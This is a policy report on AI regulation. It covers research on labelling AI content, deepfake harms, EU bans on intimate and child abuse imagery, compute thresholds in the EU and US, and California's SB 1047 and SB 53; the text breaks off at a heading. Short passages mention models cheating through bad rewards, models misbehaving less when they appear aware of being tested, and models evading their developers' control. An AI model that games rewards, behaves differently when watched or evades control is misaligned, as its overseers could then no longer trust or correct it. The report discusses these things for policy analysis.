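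The CAC official says that major platforms in China complied quickly and that labelling has expanded rapidly since the rules took effect, but a regulator has an interest in saying so. Researchers could check this independently with a test like the ones above, by uploading marked and unmarked files and counting the notices.

### What labels do to belief, sharing and persuasion

In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), Chloe Wittenberg, Ziv Epstein and colleagues tested labels on social media posts with misleading AI-generated images, in two preregistered experiments with 7,579 Americans. Some labels described how the image was made, and others warned that it could mislead. Every label reduced belief in the post's claim, but labels that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post, for example by sharing it.

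In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group saw a label attributing the message to an expert AI model, another saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and a third saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on persuasion, judgments of accuracy or willingness to share the message.

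These results are compatible because images and arguments persuade in different ways. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if a camera took it, so learning that AI made it removes the reason to believe in the flood. An argument for paying athletes, however, is equally good or bad whoever wrote it. Labels on text may still help people who want to know whether a person wrote a message, but they are a poor defence against mass-produced propaganda that relies on arguments.

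A deepfake video may still influence people who have been warned that it is fake. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky of the University of Bristol (2026) showed people deepfakes of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. In three experiments with about 670 participants in total, a specific warning that the video was fake reduced its influence, but many participants still relied on the confession, including some who believed the warning. The samples were small, and the participants had no other information about the person, which may have made the video harder to disregard. The finding is still a problem for laws that assume people will discount a video once they know it is fake.

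Labels can also reduce trust in true content. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) asked 4,976 people in the US and the UK to rate headlines. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. Labelling a headline as false had about three times as large an effect. Participants seemed to assume that AI had written the labelled headlines entirely by itself. A publisher that uses AI for a small part of a true story can therefore lose readers' trust by disclosing it, which is presumably one reason publishers wanted the EU's exemption for reviewed text.

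These were all survey experiments, in which people pay more attention to labels than they do while scrolling through a feed. The experiments also recorded what people said they would share rather than what they shared. The effects outside the surveys could easily be smaller.

### Why unlabelled fakes may gain credibility

Viewers who get used to seeing labels on AI-generated content may reasonably take the absence of a label as a sign that something is real. For example, a feed might have 1,000 videos, of which 300 are AI-generated, including 50 from people who want to deceive and never label anything. With no labels at all, a viewer who knows these totals should give any video a 30% chance of being AI-generated. If the makers of the other 250 AI videos all label them, only 50 of the 750 unlabelled videos are AI-generated, so the chance for an unlabelled video drops below 7%. Labelling the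 other videos therefore gives a sensible viewer more reason to believe the deceptive ones.

Gordon Pennycook, Adam Bear and colleagues found such an effect with warnings about false news in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). They showed headlines to 5,271 participants. When some of the false headlines carried warnings, participants rated the false ones without warnings as more accurate than a control group did. In a second experiment with 1,568 people, the researchers found the same pattern when they asked which headlines participants would consider sharing. The effect disappeared, and even reversed slightly, when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, because participants could then see that a headline without a warning hadn't necessarily been checked.

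The experiment's warnings were about falsehood rather than AI, so AI labels could have a weaker effect. That effect would also have to be weighed against the 250 videos that no longer mislead anyone. The experiment still supports California's decision to mark real recordings as well as fakes. Once viewers expect real news footage to carry a camera's signature, an unmarked video will look unverified instead of genuine.

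That benefit is years away, because the duty covers only devices that manufacturers first produce for sale in 2028 or later, and people keep phones for a long time. The duty could also hurt honest witnesses. If someone films police violence on an old phone, the video will have no signature, and an official can use that to dismiss it.

### Which harms can a label prevent?

Labels are best suited to publishers who are willing to be honest. A travel company that illustrates a hotel with an AI-generated beach can label the picture, and customers who care will look for a real photo. The company controls the label, the label is in place before anyone books, and the threat of a fine is credible because regulators can identify and find the company.

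Fraud is different because the person required to label the content is the criminal. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including a senior executive, were deepfakes. No social network was involved, and the fraudsters had no reason to add a label. The AI Act also requires providers to design chatbots and AI agents so that they tell people they are AI, but a fraudster can choose a system without this feature.

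Marks added by providers are more useful against fraud because they don't depend on the user's honesty. They might expose a fraudster who uses a mainstream app, and a mark with a unique identifier could lead investigators to an account. A more careful fraudster will download a model and run it at home, where the marks may be easy to remove. Users of an early version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public code, could switch off its watermark by deleting a line of code. California's rule for download sites is aimed at this gap, but it can't stop people from modifying a model after they download it. A provider that learns a licensed business has disabled the marks has 72 hours to end the licence or demand compliance, but it doesn't have to look for such cases. Becker, who wrote the California act, accepts that transparency alone can't prevent fraud or election misinformation.

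Sexual deepfakes are the clearest mismatch between the harm and the labeling remedy. California's legislators put them first among the harms that justified the act, but a label does almost nothing for the victim. Many viewers already know that a fake nude is fake, and the woman in it is still humiliated.

From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly from its own account. Anyone could see that an AI had made the images, so in effect every one carried a label. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

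### The EU's bans on intimate and child abuse imagery

The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Omnibus contained nothing on such images. Parliament and the Council added two bans to the list of prohibited AI practices. Both apply from 2 December 2026, which is also the marking deadline for older systems.

One ban covers AI systems that create or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, except where national law gives someone a right to handle it. Violations carry the highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, compared with up to €15 million or 3% for a missing label.

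According to Lewis Silkin, a provider breaks the law if such images are the system's intended purpose, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider hasn't taken reasonable technical measures to prevent them and to correct reported misuse. These conditions keep the ban from outlawing most image generators, which it would do if it covered every system that could conceivably produce such an image.

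An app that advertises "see anyone naked" is therefore illegal whatever safeguards it has. A general photo editor that undresses people whenever a user asks is also illegal if its provider has done nothing about it. The provider has probably complied if the editor normally refuses, one user gets around the refusal with an elaborate trick, and the provider promptly fixes the weakness. In cases between these, regulators will have to decide which safeguards are reasonable, and a company may not know in advance how many failures they will tolerate.

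The bans fit the harm much better than labels do. They apply based on what the system does to a person, whether or not anyone is fooled. They place the duty on a company that can filter requests and test its own product, and they require it to act before the image exists. Regulators can also check compliance by trying to misuse the system, which is easier than tracking down every unmarked image.

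They will work less well against people who run modified models on their own computers. They also don't cover a teenager who makes a nude image from a classmate's photograph, because the AI Act's exemption for personal use applies here too. Such cases are left to criminal law. An EU directive of 2024 gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm, and Britain has made creating them an offence even if nobody shares them. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists new civil and criminal rules, signed the same day as the state's revised marking law, against people who use deepfakes to impersonate others or to make explicit content without their consent.

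## Compute thresholds for frontier models in the US and the EU

The EU can ban an app that digitally undresses people because the app has a recognisable purpose, but a frontier model has no such purpose. The same model can explain chemistry to a student and to a terrorist, and its developer may not know how much it would help the terrorist without careful tests. Legislators who worried about catastrophe therefore wanted legal duties to depend on the model itself, and they chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, as the trigger. The EU's heavier duties for general-purpose models start above 10²⁵ operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), while California and New York regulate models above 10²⁶.

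### A number known before release

China's filing duties start at public launch, which may be too late to prevent a catastrophe. Duties meant to prevent one need to start during training, before anyone can measure what the finished model can do.

Some abilities also appear suddenly as models grow. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Early versions could hardly add or subtract, but performance jumped once training passed about 2 × 10²² operations.

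A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will use before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips in advance. This total depends on how fast the chips are and how long they run, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) compares it to the distance a car travels. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. Ten thousand of them running at full speed would take about a year to reach 10²⁶ operations.

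Researchers had also found that compute predicts performance. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). These regularities are known as scaling laws. Loss predicts practical abilities less reliably, but in 2023 the models trained with the most compute were generally also the most capable.

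### Where the two thresholds came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 set the first compute threshold in force anywhere. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to require companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was only 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, because a much smaller specialised model might help someone design a pathogen. The order also covered computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to reach 10²⁶ in less than 12 days at full speed.

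The order set these numbers provisionally and required the Commerce Department to replace and update them. Outside researchers estimated that GPT-4, the leading model of the time, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the 10²⁶ threshold was set for models that didn't exist yet. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. California's legislature had already used 10²⁶ in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and later used it again in SB 53. New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold.

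The EU's compute threshold came out of a dispute over whether to regulate general-purpose models at all. The European Parliament wanted duties for all developers of such models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European start-ups such as Mistral. Under the deal reached that December, all providers of general-purpose models have some duties, such as documentation, but only providers of models with systemic risk have heavier ones.

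The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ was low enough to include GPT-4 and probably Google's first Gemini models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) quotes the European Commission's explanation that the capabilities of models above this threshold were "not yet well enough understood". The US threshold was ten times higher because American officials wanted warning of the next generation of models, while European legislators wanted to regulate the best existing ones.

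### Counting the operations

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

*C = 6 × N × D*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. To process one token, a model performs roughly two operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each parameter.

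Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

*C = 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵*

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold but less than 40% of California's.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and *N* then counts only those. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so *C* is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is below both thresholds. On many benchmarks it matched or beat Llama 3.1, released five months earlier, with less than a tenth of the compute.

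A developer can also estimate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 16,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running for 80 days at 40% of that speed, perform about 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept either method and allow an error of 30%.

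Deciding which operations to count is harder, and Heim and Koessler note that no standard method existed in 2024. A recital to the EU's AI Act counts all computation meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training text produced by another model. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but doesn't mention synthetic data.

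Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider with its own duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1, this threshold would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than most businesses use to adapt a model.

### The EU's presumption and how to rebut it

The EU's AI Act imposes heavier duties on models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has these capabilities, but the provider can contest that presumption.

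A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate the total compute before the main training run starts, so the notice can arrive before the model exists. In the notice, the provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, doesn't pose a systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. For instance, a company whose expensive model performs poorly might submit test results showing that the model is far behind the leading ones. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider must evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

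The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, test results and reach, and it presumes a large effect on the EU market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users there. This power matters for models such as DeepSeek-V3, which the compute threshold alone would have left out.

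The Commission can adjust the threshold itself as technology changes. An earlier version of California's SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power to adjust the bill's definitions by regulation. According to a California Assembly analysis, that power was removed to win over opponents, and models below the compute threshold were excluded for the same reason. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

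### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler think regulators should use compute to decide which models to examine. In their view, regulators should then use tests to decide what safeguards each of those models needs.

For that limited purpose, compute is a useful measure because it is easy to calculate and a cloud company can check a developer's figure without seeing the model. Because compute is expensive, universities and small firms fall below a high threshold. The threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute will normally get a weaker model.

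That last point is right about large reductions in compute, but a developer could still stop training at 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations to stay under a threshold of 10²⁶. Its model would be very slightly worse than one trained up to the threshold, but no safer.

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, objects that compute is a poor measure of capability and an even poorer measure of risk. Cleaner data, better architecture and later fine-tuning can all improve a model without much extra compute. In a policy paper that draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, who ran its research lab, Cohere notes that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 outperformed Falcon, which has 180 billion parameters.

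Cohere's example compares the models by parameters, which aren't the same as compute, but it also holds for compute. Llama, the smaller model, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on about 3.5 trillion, which gives 7 × 10²³ operations for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. Falcon used about five times as much compute and still performed worse, although it was only seven months older.

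Cohere also compares compute thresholds with thresholds in other fields, such as low birth weight, which doctors treat as a warning because there is direct evidence that it leads to harm. Nobody has comparable evidence that models become dangerous at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. The history of the two numbers shows that legislators chose them by looking at which models existed.

These objections would defeat a rule that banned every model above a compute threshold. If the threshold only selects models for further testing, many false alarms are acceptable, but missing dangerous models is not. Since 2024, the evidence that compute thresholds miss such models has grown stronger.

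### How efficiency erodes a fixed threshold

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models tested on different benchmarks onto a single scale to measure progress over several years, and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Older research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* found a slower rate, equivalent to a doubling every nine months.

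If a certain capability needs 10²⁶ operations today, the amount needed after *t* years at the faster rate is 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ:

| | Sixfold improvement a year | Doubling every nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

At the faster rate, the requirement falls tenfold in about 15 months. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations when California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 would need about 10²⁵ at the start of 2027. At the slower rate, the same drop would take two and a half years. At either rate, models below the threshold would soon have the capabilities that worried legislators, unless the threshold falls too.

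The calculation assumes that every improvement works equally well at every scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. A technique the biggest developers find at 10²⁶ operations might do little for a start-up with a hundredth of the compute. The last row of the table may therefore be too pessimistic, though DeepSeek-V3 shows that large savings can reach smaller runs quickly.

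Developers' budgets keep growing, so more models pass any fixed threshold every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶. It also considers a relative threshold covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which would add a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year.

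A relative threshold keeps the regulator's workload manageable, but it rises as the leading models use more compute, so it stops covering older models that are still dangerous. A model that can help someone make a pathogen in 2026 can still do so in 2028, when a dozen better models exist. Heim and Koessler accept that it isn't obvious whether a threshold should go up or down over time. The answer depends partly on how well society has learned to defend itself against the older models.

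### Reinforcement learning, distillation and compute at run time

Scaling laws describe pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the compute used in that stage, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its presentation showed that reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as pre-training.

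Jiqizhixin, a Chinese technology site, reports in *Anthropic Makes a Rare Disclosure of Its Loss Curves* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss after pre-training but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a broad index of capabilities. Most of the difference must have come from what OpenAI did after pre-training and from how long the newer models reason before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on Epoch's own index began rising almost twice as fast in 2024, at about the time reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived.

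The EU and California include reinforcement learning in their compute totals, which is a better choice than the one Heim and Koessler recommended. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may add much more or much less capability than one used for pre-training, so two models with the same total can differ a lot in capability.

Distillation is harder for the laws to deal with. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, has it generate answers, and trains a smaller "student" model on them. The student gains some of the teacher's ability without repeating the teacher's training. Suppose a teacher with a trillion parameters generates 6 trillion tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating the text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. EU rules add these operations to the student's total, which puts even a tiny student above the 10²⁵ threshold. California's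 law doesn't clearly include them.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before the governor negotiated changes, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for them cost more than $5 million.

No training threshold counts the compute that customers use to run a model. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that AI agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more compute. A model below the threshold may therefore become more dangerous when someone with a large budget runs it, even without further training.

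### Most Claude models are below 10²⁶

The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations no longer covers every frontier model. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less compute than that, including some that were the most capable in the world when they came out. Kaplan added that many had used considerably less, and that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to recent gains.

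*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, citing a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. Outsiders' estimates had been much too high. Vladimir Nesov, who often estimates training compute on the forum, had put some of Anthropic's Opus models at 3 × 10²⁶ and now thinks they were below 10²⁶. A regulator that relied on public estimates would also have overestimated the compute.

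What the disclosure means for the law depends on how each law counts. Three invented models show the differences:

| Model | EU total | Above 10²⁵? | California total | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations of pre-training and 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning | 9 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Upgrade of that model with another 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
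| Student trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations on text that took 1.2 × 10²⁵ to generate | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Probably 6 × 10²⁴ | No |

The upgrade becomes a frontier model in California because the law adds the compute used for later modifications to the compute used for the original training. A developer that keeps improving one model will therefore pass the threshold sooner than one that trains each new model from scratch, even if the latter's models are better.

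Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a single model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic said only that "most" of its models were below the threshold, and Nesov guesses that its largest, Mythos and Fable, were above it. If so, SB 53 covers Anthropic as a company. But a Claude model that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations isn't a frontier model, so the duties tied to individual frontier models, such as publishing information at release, don't apply to it.

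Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run. Such a developer would fall outside SB 53, however large it was. This would be true even if it used ten times as much compute on experiments to find a better training recipe, because the act counts only the compute used to train the model itself.

The EU is better protected than the US for now, because its presumption covers any Claude model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. The Commission could also designate a model below 10²⁵.

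### Should the American threshold be 10²⁵?

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers. The framework it published that month would also let governments block dangerous releases (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). McCandlish argues that the higher threshold misses capable models and says it left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation. ITHome's *Anthropic Says Most Claude Models This Year Used Under 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026) also reports McCandlish's view that the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

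David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected in October to a draft federal bill with the lower threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as warning that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

A rough calculation supports part of this objection. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million. Plenty of start-ups can raise $14 million. Epoch AI also warns that a regulator with a fixed threshold must either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time.

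How much this matters depends on what the duty requires. Sending a short notice is a small burden for a company that has just spent $14 million on chips, but running a full set of safety tests might not be. The federal bill is also easier to defend if it exempts small companies in some other way, such as by revenue.

### Revenue and research spending

California and New York already combine compute and revenue thresholds. Their most demanding rules apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the California Assembly's analysis, SB 53 originally set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and legislators raised it to address opponents' concerns.

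A revenue threshold is easy to check and protects start-ups, but it measures sales rather than danger. A laboratory with billions from investors but no sales falls below it. California also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer whose revenue jumped from $50 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 wouldn't face the heavier duties until 2028. The legislature knowingly accepted this gap. In its findings, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) says that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need another law.

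A threshold based on AI research spending would more closely match how developers now make progress. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A research budget includes all of these, whereas a count of the compute used in one training run leaves out the experiments. A spending threshold would also cover laboratories that have no products to sell.

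A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists annual AI research spending above $500 million as one measure of a company's scale, alongside revenue, capital raised and 10²⁶ operations. The spending measure raises accounting problems, because a carmaker could spend that much on driver assistance without building anything like a frontier model, and a developer could reclassify research as product development.

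*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which experts wrote for the governor in 2025, was sceptical of relying on company size. It judged compute the most attractive cost-based measure, preferably combined with others.

### Measured capability and training loss

Regulating models by what they can do would be more direct. The scale that Ho and colleagues built combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so it could in principle supply a numerical threshold. A law could also name a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Under a Californian proposal described by the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), a new commission would set a capability threshold and regulate large companies whose systems exceeded it.

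Regulators can't test a model's capabilities before it exists, so they can't use capability tests to decide in advance which training runs to watch. The results also depend on the tester. AISI's findings mean that a model might fail a hacking task with a little compute and pass it with a lot, so a law would have to specify how much compute testers must allow. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold also has a reason not to try very hard to bring out its model's capabilities.

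In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss after pre-training, and not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. His limits would be voluntary, but a legislature could also use loss to trigger legal duties. Loss is a single number that developers can measure before reinforcement learning begins, and it keeps falling after many benchmarks reach their maximum.

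Kaplan's article replies to this proposal, objecting mainly that loss doesn't reflect anything that happens after pre-training. In Jiqizhixin's example from OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on the capability index (137 against 149). A limit between the two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3.

Kaplan also points out that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing how training ends, because customers don't buy a model for its loss. Making a model look worse on a capability index would mean selling a worse product or lying about it. A limit on loss alone might also push developers towards small models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because one badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat.

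Anthropic's evidence for that last claim is weak. In its automated tests of four recent Claude models, those with stronger pre-training misbehaved less, with misbehaviour scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. But the largest also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test, and that awareness may be why it misbehaved less.

In practice, OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss figures also aren't comparable, because OpenAI measures loss on its own code and Anthropic has its own measure. To compare models, a regulator would need a shared set of texts that no developer had trained on, and would have to keep it secret.

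Kaplan would track loss, capability after training and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and would have independent evaluators inside the companies test unreleased models. The EU's arrangement is the closest existing equivalent for a legislature. A compute threshold triggers the process early, the provider can use test results to get an exemption, and the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold. American states could copy this only by giving an agency the power to decide which models are covered, a power that California's legislators removed from SB 53.

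## Safety frameworks that frontier developers must publish

A compute threshold determines which developers a frontier AI law covers, but not what they must do. California has approached those duties differently each time, while keeping much the same threat model. In that model, a company trains a very capable AI system and either doesn't find out what it can do or goes ahead despite knowing. The system then helps someone build a weapon, or carries out a cyberattack that nobody ordered. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have made careless developers liable. SB 53, which became law in 2025, instead requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. In November 2026, the governor released proposals under which the state would set the standards.

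### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut down every copy under the developer's control. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a chemical attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

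Developers also had to take reasonable care, the negligence standard that Colorado chose for discrimination. If a violation hurt someone or threatened public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $140 million of compute, the maximums would be $14 million and $42 million.

Developers objected that nobody knew what reasonable care meant for such a new technology. Those who publish their models' weights also feared being held responsible for what strangers did with the models. Other critics objected to the act's scope. The California Legislature had provided for regulations under the act, subject to a new board's approval, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports the complaint that the threshold could use only compute and cost, and so might miss smaller, efficiently trained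 models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for a similar reason. He argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

Newsom was right that size is an imperfect guide to danger, as the Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations have since shown. His point about settings is weaker, because someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask an ordinary chatbot. The size argument also can't explain why he signed SB 53 a year later, since that law has the same compute threshold and applies its main duties only to companies with high revenue. The two bills differed in how much they required of developers.

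### Missing evidence as the problem

After the veto, Newsom asked the academics and policy experts Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to advise the state. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which they led, takes no position on any bill. Its starting point is that experts disagree about how likely severe harm is, and that developers keep much of the relevant evidence to themselves. The AI industry had no settled norms for what to disclose, so outsiders knew little about how companies obtained data, secured their models or tested them before release.

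As a warning from the history of other industries, the report notes that tobacco companies knew a great deal about the dangers of smoking from their own research decades before the public did. SB 1047 would have required developers to be careful, but the report focuses more on whether people outside the company can tell if they have been.

The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Developers would publish information about their safety practices, and the state would collect reports of harmful incidents and protect employees who reported dangers. Independent researchers would test models under a legal "safe harbor" that prevented companies from suing them for it. The report calls this evidence-generating policy because legislators could use what they learned to write better rules later.

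Disclosure is bound to look like a good solution if the problem is defined as a lack of information. Kaminski described this trap, in which people redefine a harm to fit the legal instrument they use against it. Legislators can learn from disclosure that a developer's safeguards against biological weapons are poor, but disclosure doesn't improve those safeguards unless embarrassment or a later law makes the developer act.

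### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
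- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition leaves out a lot of serious harm. If an AI agent stole $10,000 from each of 200,000 people in separate attacks, the $2 billion in losses would arguably not come from a single incident, as the definition requires. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The definition also excludes the risk from information that people could already find in much the same form elsewhere, such as in a chemistry textbook.

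The main duty is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". It applies only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

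The act doesn't specify the answers. For instance, a company might promise not to release a model that can help novices make a dangerous virus until its filters block 99% of test requests. It would then have to keep that promise, but it could lower the figure to 90% if it published the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. Smaller frontier developers' reports contain little more than the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe the kind of material removed and keep the full text for five years.

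SB 53 also covers models that a company hasn't released, which China's filing system mostly doesn't. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public can't see these summaries. The office also receives reports of critical safety incidents.

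A developer may not punish or silence a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the act. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

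SB 53's whistleblower protections cover dangers from any general-purpose model a frontier developer makes, including one trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, so in that respect they are broader than the rest of the law. But they protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer without those responsibilities who discovers a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. An earlier version also protected contractors, according to the California Assembly's analysis.

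The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in the large category, that is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The act sets no fine for smaller frontier developers, although some of its duties also apply to them.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

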